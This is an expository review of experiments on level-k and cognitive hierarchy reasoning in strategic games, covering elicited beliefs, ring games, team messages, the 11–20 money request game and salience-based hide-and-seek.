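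Expecting a mixture can change a player's choice. Suppose she thinks a share α of opponents will pick 14 and the rest 11. She then expects 46 + 65α points from 11 and 108 − 100α from 8, so 8 is better only if α is below 62/165, or about 38 percent. A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy with an average level of 1.5 puts 40 percent of opponents at level 0, so she picks 11, and anyone who saw only her choice would call her level 1.

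In the experiment, 40 students played eleven such games without feedback. Another 81 students, who never played, forecast the choices of 20 of the players. For each game, the forecasters stacked 20 boxes above the numbers, and each box that overlapped with an actual choice raised their chance of winning $5 instead of $1. The table gives the percentage of choices and the percentage of boxes on each level's number.

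| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Other numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices | 13.6 | 29.3 | 20.2 | 6.4 | 0.9 | 29.6 |
| Forecasts | 12.9 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 54.8 |

A uniform forecast would put just under 5 percent on each level's number. On average, the forecasters assigned probabilities well above that to the numbers for levels 0, 1 and 2.

A forecaster counted as expecting a level if she put at least 16 of her 220 boxes on its numbers, which few random forecasters would do, and stacked them clearly higher there than on the numbers in the gaps on either side. By this standard, 39 of the 81 forecasters expected an unbroken run of levels starting from 0. Six expected only level 0, 15 expected levels 0 and 1, 12 expected levels 0 to 2, and six expected longer runs. So 33 forecasters, or 41 percent, expected a mixture of the kind that cognitive hierarchy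 describes. Someone who was certain of a single level but placed her boxes noisily wouldn't produce these separate piles.

The other 42 forecasters were not strict level-k believers either. Fragiadakis and colleagues measured how concentrated the forecasts were by adding up the squared heights of the stacks. Someone who put all 20 boxes on a single number in each game would score 4,400, and the most even forecasts possible would score 244. The 42 averaged 444, so at most two of them could have been certain of a single number in every game.

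Some of the 42 may have held the uniform belief of level 1, which this method can't detect because it only identifies forecasts concentrated on particular numbers. As a group they favoured high numbers, so they can't all have held that belief. They were also about as confident in their forecasts as the other 39, and Fragiadakis and colleagues infer that they expected the players to be erratic.

The question may have encouraged mixtures. Hardly anyone asked about 20 people would predict that they will all do the same thing, whereas a question about one opponent invites a single answer. Fragiadakis and colleagues saw this as a reason to ask about a group, because they suspected that questions about one person produce forecasts that are too extreme. Because the forecasters never played, the experiment doesn't show whether they would have acted on the mixtures they predicted.

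### The shape and order of the forecasts

Cognitive hierarchy models usually assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution. Fragiadakis and colleagues tested whether Poisson or equal shares came closer to the beliefs of the 18 forecasters who expected at least three levels, and Poisson came closer for 16 of them. The test favors Poisson because they fitted its parameter separately to each person, while equal shares have no parameter to fit. Twelve of the 18 expected exactly three levels, so for them the one fitted parameter had to account for only two independent shares.

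The fitted values have a median of 1.52, very close to the average level of 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggested from people's choices. The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing, though. A forecaster who puts many boxes on 11 may be thinking of level-1 players, level-2 players who expect many 14s, or both.

The software also recorded the order in which people placed their boxes. This order didn't affect their pay, and the instructions never mentioned it. After placing a box on one level's number, people tended to place the next box on the same number or on that of the next level up. They moved from level 0 to level 1 about 171 more times than if they had placed the same boxes in random order, and from level 1 back to level 0 about 71 fewer times.

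Fragiadakis and colleagues conclude that people think through the levels in sequence. That may be right, but the levels also run from right to left on the screen, so someone who had already decided on her whole forecast and filled it in from the right would leave the same record. A game whose levels jumped back and forth across the screen would distinguish the two explanations.

### What people think others expect of them

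Level-k also predicts second-order beliefs. A level-2 player thinks her opponent is level 1, so if asked what he expects her to do, she should say he considers all her actions equally likely, even though she knows which one she will choose. The table shows these predictions for Row in game G1, again with an average level of 1.5 for the cognitive hierarchy. The last column averages only over opponents above level 0, since level-0 opponents have no expectations.

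| Row's type | What Row expects (l, m, r) | What Row thinks Column expects (T, M, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Level-k, level 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 each |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 2 | 0.73, 0.13, 0.13 | 1/3 each |
| Level-k, level 3 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, level 3 | 0.51, 0.40, 0.09 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 |

At level 2, the two models predict the same second-order belief and differ only in the first-order belief. At level 3, they differ in both. A uniform second-order belief is weak evidence of level 2 by itself, because someone who has never considered what Column thinks would probably report it too. It indicates level 2 only when the same person also expects l.

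In their 2001 experiment, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker asked each subject for a decision, a first-order belief and a second-order belief, and varied the order of the three tasks between treatments. They estimated eight models of behaviour from the decisions and stated beliefs. The abstract of their 2008 article covers only first-order beliefs. A subject can reach a level-2 forecast just by averaging the opponent's payoffs, so second-order beliefs could show whether she had followed the reasoning the model describes.

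In *First- and Second-order Subjective Expectations in Strategic Decision-Making*, Manski and Neri (2013) elicited both kinds of belief as probabilities in a hide-and-seek game and asked whether they were coherent. Weak coherence requires the two beliefs to rank events in the same order, while strong coherence requires them to give each event the same probability. Manski and Neri report that subjects differed from one another.

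To compare the two beliefs, we need to assume how an opponent acts on what he expects, and the obvious assumption is that he best-replies. A level-2 Row in G1 is then strongly coherent because she thinks Column has a uniform belief, his best reply to it is l, and she is certain he will play l. A level-2 Row in the cognitive hierarchy is only weakly coherent. Her second-order belief also implies l with certainty, but she gives l a probability of only 0.73 because she thinks some opponents don't reason at all. A player who isn't strongly coherent may therefore believe she faces a mix of opponents, rather than be confused.

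Hide-and-seek, however, is a poor game for measuring levels. If there are two equally good places to hide, a player with a uniform belief is indifferent between them. If indifferent players choose each place equally often, every level has uniform beliefs of every order.

Wang's centipede experiment tested more directly whether people think their opponents act on their own beliefs. The game had three stages, and 120 subjects played one of its two versions for 15 rounds. The first mover chose a plan and guessed whether the second mover would end the game or continue. The second mover then assigned a percentage to each of the six combinations of plan and guess, so Wang could see whether second movers expected first movers' plans to fit their guesses.

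Second movers often didn't fully expect this. They believed in the first mover's rationality more often in the constant-sum version. In that version, as they gained experience, it also became more common for them to believe initially that she was rational and that she believed in their rationality. Part of the doubt may come from how Wang recorded the first mover's belief. A first mover who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that her opponent will continue should guess that he will stop, but her best plan is to continue, because continuing has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance is above one third. A second mover who expects her to make this guess and follow this plan has no reason to think she is irrational. Even so, the certainty that level-k requires from level 2 up seems too strong.

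### Expecting others to stop, or being unable to go on

According to the model, a level-2 player stops after two steps because she expects others to take only one. She might instead stop because she can't manage a third. The two explanations predict the same choices in most games. Asking for beliefs may not distinguish them either, because someone who can't work out what a sophisticated opponent will do has no clear belief to report.

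Ring games can test this with choices alone. Four players sit in a circle, and each one's payoff depends on her own action and the next player's. Only Player 4 has a dominant action. Player 3 has to work out Player 4's choice, Player 2 the choices of both, and Player 1 the choices of all three. Subjects take every seat in two games that differ only in Player 4's payoffs. In one pair, for instance, Player 4's dominant action switches from b to c, which changes Player 3's best reply from c to a, Player 2's from a to b, and Player 1's from b to a. A level-1 player changes her action only in seat 4, a level-2 player also in seat 3, and so on. The experimenter doesn't have to assume anything about how level-0 plays.

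Kneeland (2015) used these games and found that 93 percent of subjects were rational, 71 percent also believed that others were, 44 percent went one order further and 22 percent at least one more. Jin (2018), in *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?*, added a version in which Player 3 moves last, after seeing what the others have done. Player 3 no longer has to predict anything, and about 96 percent of subjects in that seat chose the best reply. A level-2 subject in seat 2 therefore has little reason to doubt Player 3. If she now chooses correctly, her beliefs had held her back, whereas if she still fails, she probably can't follow the chain of reasoning that far.

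In seat 2, correct choices rose from about 55 percent to 68 percent when Player 3 moved last. In seat 3 of the original games, where the chain is one link shorter, 78 percent of choices were correct. Very roughly, doubts about Player 3 account for 13 points of the gap between the two seats and the extra link for 10, although the payoffs also differed between the games.

Jin then classified individual subjects, with these results for levels 2 and 3:

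| Level in the original games | Subjects | Limited by ability | Limited by beliefs | Neither group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| Level 3 | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

According to the abstract of the published version, Jin (2021), more than half of these subjects had reached the limit of their ability. In the 2018 figures, this is true only if we exclude the 12 who fitted neither group (41 of 77, against 41 of all 89). Either way, each explanation applies to many subjects. At level 2, those held back by beliefs did much better than those held back by ability on a short test of whether people reflect before answering, as we would expect if the two groups really differ. At level 3 there was no clear difference.

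The classification is fairly rough. Only 32 percent of the 179 subjects matched one of levels 1 to 4 exactly in the original games, so Jin allowed one deviation in eight choices. The classification of the lower types appeared less robust when Jin assumed a uniform level-0 instead. Subjects also had only a minute for each decision, so "ability" here includes how quickly and how hard they were willing to think. But the sequential games may be easier to follow, in which case Jin has undercounted the people limited by ability in the original games.

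Other experiments suggest a larger role for people's expectations about their opponents. In the 11–20 game of Arad and Rubinstein (2012), which Jin describes, players ask for an amount between 11 and 20 and get a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the opponent. The reasoning is very simple, yet most people took no more than three steps. In the guessing-game experiment of *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, subjects' levels depended on how sophisticated they thought their opponents were. Jin also cites Gill and Prowse, who found that people with high cognitive ability adjusted to the ability of their opponents while people with low ability did not. Expectations may matter mainly for people who are able to reason through more steps.

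People can hold the level-1 belief, that opponents choose uniformly at random, and still not play level 1. In a control task in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), subjects played a guessing game against computers that they knew would choose this way. Of the 72 subjects, 59 found the best reply and 13 (18 percent) did not.

Bosch-Rosa and Meissner (2020), in *The one player guessing game*, had each subject play both sides of a two-player guessing game, which removed any role for beliefs about others. A majority failed to understand the game. Those who understood it better also predicted other people more accurately and chose better responses to their own predictions. It is therefore hard to treat ability and belief as separate limits on reasoning, because forming a good belief takes some of the same understanding as acting on it.

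### Playing against perfectly rational robots

Another way to control expectations is to replace the opponents. In *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2025) analysed the choices of 293 students in Taiwan who played ring games and two-person guessing games, each under two conditions. In one, subjects played against computers and were told that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, believed that everyone else did too, and believed that everyone knew this about them. In the other, subjects played against choices that other students had made earlier. Chen, Fong and Lin measured a subject's level by the number of rounds of deletion her choices survived, which requires no assumption about level-0.

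Equilibrium play rose only moderately against the robots, by 13 to 16 percentage points in the guessing games and by 10 to 15 points in the first three seats of the ring games. About 70 percent of subjects stayed below the third level overall, whereas nearly everyone should have played the equilibrium if low levels came only from low expectations of others. Either most of them had reached the limit of their reasoning, or they didn't believe or understand the description of the robots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such a circular description might confuse some subjects and coach others.

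Their other main finding is about whether people's levels are stable across games. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014) had found no correlation between people's levels in two families of games. Chen and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that levels in the ring games and guessing games were unrelated when subjects played against robots, but not when they played against recorded human choices. This would make sense if people have a fairly steady capacity for reasoning but change their expectations of other people from game to game, as most of the Paris subjects seemed to.

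However, only 38 percent of subjects had the same level in both families of games, and most of them were at the lowest or highest level. Most level-2 subjects in the ring games dropped to level 1 in the guessing games, and nobody was at level 3 in both. Also, the test rejected independence in one condition but not in the other, which doesn't establish that the conditions differ. The experiment is better evidence that expectations lower some people's observed levels than that everyone has a fixed underlying level.

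Some subjects responded to the robots by playing safe. Among those at level 2 in the ring games, 43 percent chose the actions with the highest minimum payoff in the seats that required reasoning above their level, compared with 24 percent when they faced human choices. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland (2021) describe a type of player who might do this. She thinks her opponent may be rational, perhaps more so than she is, but she can't model him well enough to predict what he will do. In these ring games, the safe actions are also the best replies to uniform play, so her choices in those seats would look like level 1. Her stated beliefs would look like level 1 too if she reported her ignorance as equal probabilities, even though she doesn't think her opponent plays at random.

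## Level-0 beliefs found in team messages (Burchardi and Penczynski, 2014, and its 2026 replication)

Someone who reports equal probabilities may expect random play or may just have no idea what to expect, and no stated probability shows where her reasoning began. Burchardi and Penczynski (2014), in *Out of your mind*, therefore gave people a reason to explain their choices in writing, and searched the explanations for the starting point of the level-k model. This starting point is what a player above level 0 thinks non-strategic people would do. It is called the level-0 belief, although level-0 players don't hold it.

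### A message to a partner

The experiment randomly pairs subjects into anonymous teams. The teams compete with each other, and partners split their winnings equally. Each subject enters a suggested decision and writes one message of any length. The partners then see each other's suggestion and message, and each enters a final decision. The computer picks one of the two final decisions at random as the team's action.

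Half the time, a subject's earnings depend on her partner's decision, which she can influence only through her message. She writes the message before seeing anything from her partner, so the reasoning in it is her own.

Penczynski's *Persuasion* (2015) analyses messages from the 2014 study's guessing game, in which teams tried to name two thirds of the average of all teams' numbers. Players were more likely to move towards a partner's number when the partner's message showed more steps of reasoning. Of 22 players who received a lower number from such a partner, 19 lowered their own. Of 22 who received a higher number from a partner with fewer steps, only nine raised theirs.

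Still, subjects have an incentive to persuade their teammates, which is slightly different from an incentive to report their reasoning. A subject may leave out a premise that seems too obvious to mention, or give a neater argument than the one she followed.

### From text to levels

Research assistants who know the level-k model code the messages. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, repeated the procedure at the University of Virginia and printed the instructions. In the first stage, two coders see only the messages. For each message, they note the lowest level it clearly shows and any level-0 belief, meaning a number that the writer starts from and didn't derive from an earlier step. In the second stage, they also see the suggested decisions and note the highest level that would fit. They work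 separately, then try to reconcile their answers, and they leave a field blank if the text doesn't support an inference.

A player's level and level-0 belief are hard to judge separately. One player in the 2014 study suggested 23, explaining that others would pick fairly small numbers, below 50, and that two thirds of "their 30-40" would be 20 to 25. If the player's reasoning began at 30 to 40, the level-0 belief is about 35 and the player is level 1, since two thirds of 35 is 23.3. But the player may have thought that others had already taken two thirds of a number near 50. The level-0 belief is then about 52 and the player is level 2, since two thirds of two thirds of 52 is 23.1. The suggested number fits both readings, so the coder has to choose between them based on the wording of the message.

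Coders tend to agree on the levels. In a check described in *Persuasion*, eight people coded the same messages, and at least six of them chose the same minimum level for 90 percent of the nonempty messages. But the check didn't cover level-0 beliefs, and coders who learned the same model from the same instructions could misread messages in the same way. The coders in the replication gave the same minimum and maximum level to only 28 of the 72 subjects.

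### The guessing game in both studies

Both studies used the same task, with a multiple of two thirds and whole numbers from 0 to 100.

| | 2014 study | 2026 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 84 | 72 |
| Average suggested number | 43.9 | 36.6 |
| Messages with a level-0 belief | 36 | 35 |
| Average level-0 belief | 55.3 | 57.6 |
| Standard deviation of these beliefs | 12.3 | 21.3 |
| Share at exactly 50 | 58% | 37% |
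| Players coded as level 0 | 17 (20%) | 11 (15%) |
| Their average suggested number | 62.4 | 49.8 |
| Test that their numbers are uniform | p = 0.021 | p = 0.332 |

The Virginia students chose lower numbers than those in London, with an average very close to the 36.73 in Nagel's original sessions, but the starting beliefs in the two studies were similar. The starting average of 50 that level-k theorists usually assume looks roughly right. Burchardi and Penczynski reported that level-0 beliefs did not differ significantly from 50. Wang and colleagues tested the mean in the same data and found it above 50 (p = 0.015), as it was in their own (p = 0.043). The median was exactly 50 in both studies, so the two papers may have reached different conclusions about the 2014 data because they used different tests. The gap from 50 makes little practical difference, since a level-1 player who starts from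 55.3 or 57.6 names 37 or 38 instead of 33.

One suggested explanation for the high average is that the fraction 2/3 draws people towards 67. If so, a fraction of 1/3 should draw them towards 33. The Virginia students also played the game with 1/3, and their level-0 beliefs averaged 54, well above 33 and not clearly different from 50. But they had just played with 2/3 and may have kept their earlier starting point.

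This evidence doesn't show that people imagine uniform play. Only the average matters for the best reply, so the coders recorded a single number. A recorded 50, like the spikes in Nagel's game, fits both uniform play and a level-0 player who always chooses 50. In the coding instructions' example of a level-1 message, the writer expects the others all to choose "a number of about 50–55", which is far from uniform. The text could in principle distinguish the two beliefs, but the coding discards most of the messages' information about the distribution people had in mind.

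### The players who didn't reason

The messages also identify actual level-0 players, who, for example, pick a favourite number or guess. Estimates from choices usually find few or none. Players whose minimum and maximum levels were both zero made up a fifth of subjects in the first study and 15 percent in the second. Other ways of counting give more. The abstract of the 2014 paper estimates that about a third played non-strategically, and *Persuasion* counts 41 of 84, using only the minimum level and treating six empty messages as level 0. Some of these people probably reasoned more than they wrote.

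Whether level-0 players choose uniformly remains unclear. The first study rejected uniformity and the replication didn't, but the replication had only 11 level-0 players. With 11 players, the standard test rejects uniformity only if the observed cumulative distribution differs from the uniform one by at least about 39 percentage points at some point. With 17 players, the threshold is still 32 points. The choices of the two groups of level-0 players also didn't differ very clearly (p = 0.072), so the results don't show that non-strategic students in Virginia choose uniformly and those in London don't.

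The same caution applies to a more encouraging result, that level-0 beliefs match what level-0 players do. In the replication, the beliefs averaged 57.6 and the choices 49.8, which was not a significant difference. But with only 35 beliefs and 11 choices, both widely spread, a test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true averages were roughly 22 to 25 points apart. Pooling the level-0 players from both studies gives an average choice of 57.4, which is close to the stated beliefs and supports the match better than either study alone.

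More than half of the messages in each study contained no level-0 belief that the coders could identify. Some came from level-0 players, who don't need one, but in the replication, at least 12 of the 47 subjects who clearly best-replied to something also never stated their level-0 belief. The subjects who did state one may not be typical. A starting point of 50 is easier to justify in a sentence than a vague feeling that others will go fairly high, which could make 50 too common in the data. It could also be too rare, if people who start from 50 find it too obvious to mention.

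Penczynski estimated the missing starting beliefs by working backwards from each player's number and level, multiplying the number by 3/2 once for each step. This gave an average starting belief of 53.5 for all 84 players. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because level-0 players have no steps to undo, so the formula returns their own choice.

### An obvious place to start

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, tried to design a game that removes the uncertainty about level-0. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for one less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. Somebody who doesn't want to think about the opponent will ask for 20, the largest sure amount. Level 1 then asks for 19, level 2 for 18 and level 3 for 17.

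Among 108 economics students in Tel Aviv, 6 percent asked for 20, 12 percent for 19, 30 percent for 18 and 32 percent for 17. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, half of all requests would be 15 or 16, but only 7 percent of the students' requests were. Most of the students who asked for 17, 18 or 19 later explained their choice in terms of level-k steps.

The game is a good measure of levels partly because level 1 doesn't depend much on what level-0 does. A request of 19 earns 19 + 20/10 = 21 on average against uniform play, and no other request earns more than 20. A level-1 player therefore asks for 19 whether she expects 20 for certain or thinks all ten numbers are equally likely, so we can't tell from her request which she believes.

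Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the “11–20” Game*, rearranged the game so that it does matter. They put the ten amounts in a row of boxes and gave the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the opponent's. With the numbers in ascending order this is the original game. In the Extreme version, 20 stays on the right but the others run downwards:

| Box, from left to right | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 20 |
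|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, if level-0 picks 20 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average payoff against uniform play | 21 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 20 |

If level-0 picks 20, a level-1 player picks the adjacent 11 and expects 31. Most people should therefore choose 11, 12 or 13, the choices of levels 1 to 3. Instead, they chose 19 and 20. Treating 19 as a level-9 choice would mean that many people reason through nine steps in this game but no more than three in the original.

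A uniform level-0 removes this absurdity. Level 1 then takes 19, and level 2 takes 20, because no box lies to the left of 19. But the uniform version didn't predict well overall. Goeree and colleagues fitted several models to the original game and used them to predict choices in five variants. They scored the predictions on a scale where random guessing gets 0 and matching the observed frequencies exactly gets 100. When they allowed for payoff-sensitive errors, level-k scored 49 with a uniform level-0 and 60 with a level-0 that picks 20.

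### Expecting other people to make mistakes

Noisy introspection, the model Goeree and colleagues prefer, scored 81, and QRE scored 79. Noisy introspection also starts from uniform play. Level 1 replies noisily to uniform play, using QRE's logit rule with 1/μ in place of λ, so a larger μ means more noise. Level 2 replies noisily to level 1's noisy play, and so on, whereas players in the usual level-k model with errors make mistakes but expect others not to. Setting μ to zero turns noisy introspection into level-k with a uniform level-0. Letting the number of reasoning steps grow without limit leads to QRE, if the process converges.

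Expecting errors changes how a level-2 player plays the Extreme game. At the fitted μ of 1.86, level 1 picks 19 about 34 percent of the time, and 18 and 20 about 20 percent each. A level-2 player who foresees this expects 19 + 20 × 0.20, or about 22.9, from taking 19, because about a fifth of her opponents will be in the next box. She picks 19 about 62 percent of the time. Without noise, she would be sure that her opponent takes 19 and would choose 20. Noisy introspection thus explains the many choices of 19 with one or two steps of reasoning. Choosing 19 gives up one point compared with 20 and may win 20 more.

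Goeree and colleagues also paid subjects to forecast how many of the 23 others in their session would choose each box. In the games with amounts from 11 to 20, none of the 216 forecasts put everyone in one box, and 87 percent spread them over three to seven boxes. Level-k predicted these beliefs slightly worse than a uniform guess, while noisy introspection and QRE did far better.

This is good evidence that people aren't certain what others will do, but weaker evidence that they expect others' choices to be noisy. As with Fragiadakis and colleagues' forecasters, asking about a whole group encourages a spread of answers. Someone who expects a mixture of error-free level-0, level-1 and level-2 players would also spread her forecast. Goeree and colleagues left out the cognitive hierarchy model, whose players have such expectations, because they judged that it performs much like the models they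 included.

### Messages in the Extreme game

Wang and colleagues had their 72 subjects play the Extreme game with the same message procedure. Choices again clustered at 19 and 20, with 47 subjects suggesting one or the other. The messages show two departures from the assumption that level-0 picks 20.

Of the 31 subjects the coders classified as level 0, only 12 (39 percent) suggested 20, eight suggested 19, and the other 11 suggested various lower numbers. The coders also found level-0 beliefs in 21 messages. Thirteen of these beliefs included only 20. Across all 21, 70 percent of the weight was on 20, and most of the rest was on 19, 18 and 17. Wang and colleagues reject the hypothesis that either distribution is entirely at 20, but a single exception would be enough to refute it, so the percentages are more informative than the p-values.

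Players above level 0 seem to have overestimated how many level-0 opponents would choose the largest number, but the evidence is borderline. Because some messages named several numbers, the researchers drew beliefs at random from those stated and compared them with the level-0 choices, repeating this 100,000 times. The median p-value was 0.043.

Wang and colleagues propose that a more realistic level-0 explains the choices of 19 and 20 without any appeal to noise. Suppose a player replies to what the 31 level-0 subjects actually did. Her main options are:

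- 20, which earns 20 for certain.
- 11, which earns 11 + 20 × 12/31 = 18.7, because too few opponents take 20 to make up for the low amount.
- 19, which earns 19 plus 20 times the share who take 18. This beats 20 if the share is above 5 percent.

The published mean, median and standard deviation imply that three or four of the 31 took 18. The best reply is therefore 19, which earns between 20.9 and 21.6. Level 1 then plays 19 and level 2 plays 20, as they do with a uniform level-0. The result is fragile, because 20 would be the best reply if only one of the 31 had taken 18.

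A more serious difficulty is that players in the level-k model reply to their beliefs about level-0, whether or not those beliefs are true, and these players' beliefs were inaccurate. Against the average stated belief, choosing 11 earns 11 + 20 × 0.70 = 25, while choosing 19 earns 19 + 20 × 0.105 = 21.1. The best reply is therefore 11, as in the standard account, and choosing 11 earns more than choosing 20 as long as a player gives 20 a probability above 45 percent. Only a player with an unusual or accurate belief would choose 19 at level-1. Wang and colleagues say more cautiously that the stated beliefs point in the direction of their explanation, which is true of the few that leave 20 out.

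The level-0 players themselves account for more of the pattern. Twenty of the 47 subjects who suggested 19 or 20 were coded as level 0. Thirty-four of the 47 mentioned wanting a secure payoff, and seven mentioned not wanting the other team to win the bonus at their expense. Choosing 19 suits both motives because it is at the left end of the row, where nobody can undercut a player.

But such people may still be strategic. A message might recommend 19 because it pays almost as much as 20 and might win the bonus. A coder who sees no response to a particular belief about the opponent would call this level 0, while Goeree and colleagues would call it level 1, a sensible response to an opponent who could choose any number. How much the two explanations disagree depends on how the coders treated such messages.

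The number of level-0 players also varied a great deal between games. Of the same 72 people, 11 were level-0 players in the guessing game with two thirds, 31 in the Extreme game and 13 in the original 11–20 game. Subjects always played the original version last, so practice may explain part of the fall from 31 to 13. Even so, the difference between the guessing game and the Extreme game suggests that whether someone reasons strategically depends heavily on the game she is playing.

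### Levels from choices and levels from messages

Everyone played both kinds of game, so Wang and colleagues could test whether people who reason further in one also reason further in the other. Levels inferred from choices were almost uncorrelated between the guessing game and the Extreme game (rank correlation −0.02). The correlations were higher for levels inferred from the messages, at 0.26 for the minimum levels (p = 0.096) and 0.27 for the maximum levels (p = 0.055). The researchers suggest that some of the instability found in earlier experiments may come from analysts assuming the wrong level-0 when they infer levels from choices.

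That is plausible, and most to be expected with this pair of games. Under the choice-based measure, choosing 19 in the Extreme game counts as the deepest reasoning, although many people who chose it were at level 0. A measure this poor would hide a correlation even if people's levels were perfectly stable. The original 11–20 game would make a fairer comparison because choices track levels much better there.

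The evidence for stability is also weak. The p-values imply that the message correlations use about 43 and 50 subjects, the ones whose messages the coders could classify in both games. With 43 subjects, a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with true values from about −0.05 to 0.5. The choice correlation uses all 72 subjects, so part of the difference between it and the message correlations could come from dropping people who wrote little. Some people may also explain themselves more fully than others, and the coders would then give them higher minimum levels in both games even if they reasoned no further. Different pairs of coders classified the two games, so one coder's habits can't explain the correlation.

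Wang and colleagues' hypothesis can't account for all of the instability in other experiments. Most of the Paris subjects stated beliefs that put them at different levels in different matrix games, and the researchers did not infer those beliefs from choices.

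## Salient and central options in place of a uniform level-0 (Wolff's experiments)

The team messages showed that people often start from an option that stands out, such as the largest sum on offer. Labels and positions can also make an option stand out, even when they don't affect payoffs. They matter most in hide-and-seek games, where the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider, and the hider wins by choosing a different one. With a uniform level-0, level-k predicts random play in these games, as equilibrium does, but real players systematically depart from this.

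### Four boxes in a row

In the 1990s, Rubinstein and colleagues asked one player to hide a prize in a row of four boxes marked A, B, A, A, and another to look for it by opening one box. In *Fatal Attraction*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) pooled six versions of this experiment, with 624 hiders and 560 seekers. Hiders chose the third box most often (37 percent), even though seekers were also most likely to look there (46 percent). Neither group chose any other box more than 22 percent of the time.

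Crawford and Iriberri explain this with a level-0 that favours salient places. B has a unique label and two of the As are at the ends of the row, so the third box is the least salient. Their level-0 is the same for hiders and seekers and exists only in other players' minds. In the version that fits best, level-0 is more likely to pick each end box than B. For example, it might pick the four boxes with probabilities of 30, 27, 13 and 30 percent.

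A level-1 hider uses the third box, where a level-0 seeker looks only 13 percent of the time. A level-1 seeker opens one of the end boxes, where a level-0 hider is most likely to put the prize. A level-2 hider expects the seeker to open an end box, so B and the third box are equally safe. A level-2 seeker expects a level-1 hider and opens the third box. A level-3 hider therefore uses any box except the third, while a level-3 seeker opens either B or the third box. With ties broken evenly, the choices are:

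| Level | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Third box | Either end |
| L2 | B or third box | Third box |
| L3 | Either end or B | B or third box |
| L4 | Either end | Either end or B |

If s1, s2 and s3 are the shares of levels 1 to 3, then s1 + s2/2 of the hiders and s2 + s3/2 of the seekers choose the third box. Crawford and Iriberri estimate these shares at 19, 32 and 24 percent, with the other 25 percent at level 4. This puts 35 percent of hiders and 44 percent of seekers at the third box, close to the actual figures. Seekers choose it more often than hiders whenever levels 2 and 3 together are more than twice as common as level 1, so the model can explain the difference without assuming that the two roles think differently.

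However, several rival models fit slightly better, including a level-k model whose level-0 avoids salient boxes and an equilibrium model in which players like or dislike certain boxes for their own sake. Crawford and Iriberri prefer their own version partly because its assumptions seem more natural, but that depends on the third box being the least salient, which they inferred from earlier researchers' remarks and from the choices themselves.

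### Measuring what stands out

Wolff (2015), in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, measured salience in six ways, each with different participants. Some clicked on one of the four boxes, with no game and no reward. Others earned up to 50 cents for guessing how those clicks had been distributed, and one group did this just after playing hide-and-seek. The rest rated or ranked the boxes by how conspicuous they were.

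| Measure | First A | B | Third box (A) | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks, percent | 21 | 38 | 35 | 6 |
| Guessed clicks, percent | 21 | 41 | 22 | 15 |
| Guessed clicks after playing, percent | 19 | 39 | 24 | 18 |
| Average rank (1 is most salient) | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Rating after hearing about the game | 3.8 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

B came first on every measure, and the third box never came last. The published version, *Elicited salience and salience-based level-k* (Wolff, 2016), adds three more measures with the same result. The guesses are particularly relevant to level-k because people were paid to state what others do when they have no strategic reason to favor any option, which is close to the definition of a level-0 belief.

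Wolff then replaced the model's assumed values with the measured ones and re-estimated the share of players at each level. With Crawford and Iriberri's level-0, the predicted shares for each box were typically off by 1.6 percentage points (the root mean squared error). With the best of the measured patterns, they were off by 8.3 points, hardly better than the 9.8 points for equilibrium.

In that pattern, B is the most salient box and the last A is the least salient, so level-1 hiders choose the last A and level-1 seekers choose B. No level from level-1 up chooses the third box more than a third of the time, and level-0 chooses it 35 percent of the time. Therefore, no mix of levels can produce the 46 percent of seekers who opened it.

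Wolff fixed most of the problem with a small change to the model. Instead of breaking ties evenly, indifferent players favour the more salient boxes, and the next level anticipates this. Given the guesses that people made after playing, level-2 hiders want to avoid B but don't care which A they use, so they now choose the three As with probabilities of 31, 39 and 30 percent. A level-3 seeker, who would have opened each A a third of the time, now always opens the third box. This reduces the typical error to 3.1 points, with no actual level-0 players.

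The repair is plausible, since people with no reason to prefer one box probably tend to choose the one that stands out. But it makes the model very sensitive to small differences in how often boxes are chosen. If one box leads by eight points among level-2 hiders, level-3 seekers choose it with certainty instead of one time in three. When Wolff used the conspicuousness ratings instead of the guesses, the modified model was still off by 8.6 points.

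### When both players want to differ

The modified model then failed in a discoordination game, where both players win only if they choose different boxes. Of 72 participants, 40 percent chose the third box and 26 percent chose B. With the level shares estimated from hide-and-seek, the model predicted 28 percent for the third box and 44 percent for B.

One possible reason is that people disagree about what is salient. Only 60 percent of these participants thought that B had received the most clicks. Wolff therefore built a separate level-0 for each person from their own guesses about the clicks. For example, someone who guessed 10, 45, 15 and 30 percent should choose the first box at levels 1 and 3, because a level-0 opponent is least likely to take it. At levels 2 and 4, the same person should choose one of the other three, favouring the more salient ones.

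Even this version fitted badly. The best estimate put 91 percent of participants at level 0, so the steps of reasoning explained almost nothing. The model still predicted B as the most common choice. Its typical error was 10 percentage points, and forecasting 25 percent for every box would have done about as well.

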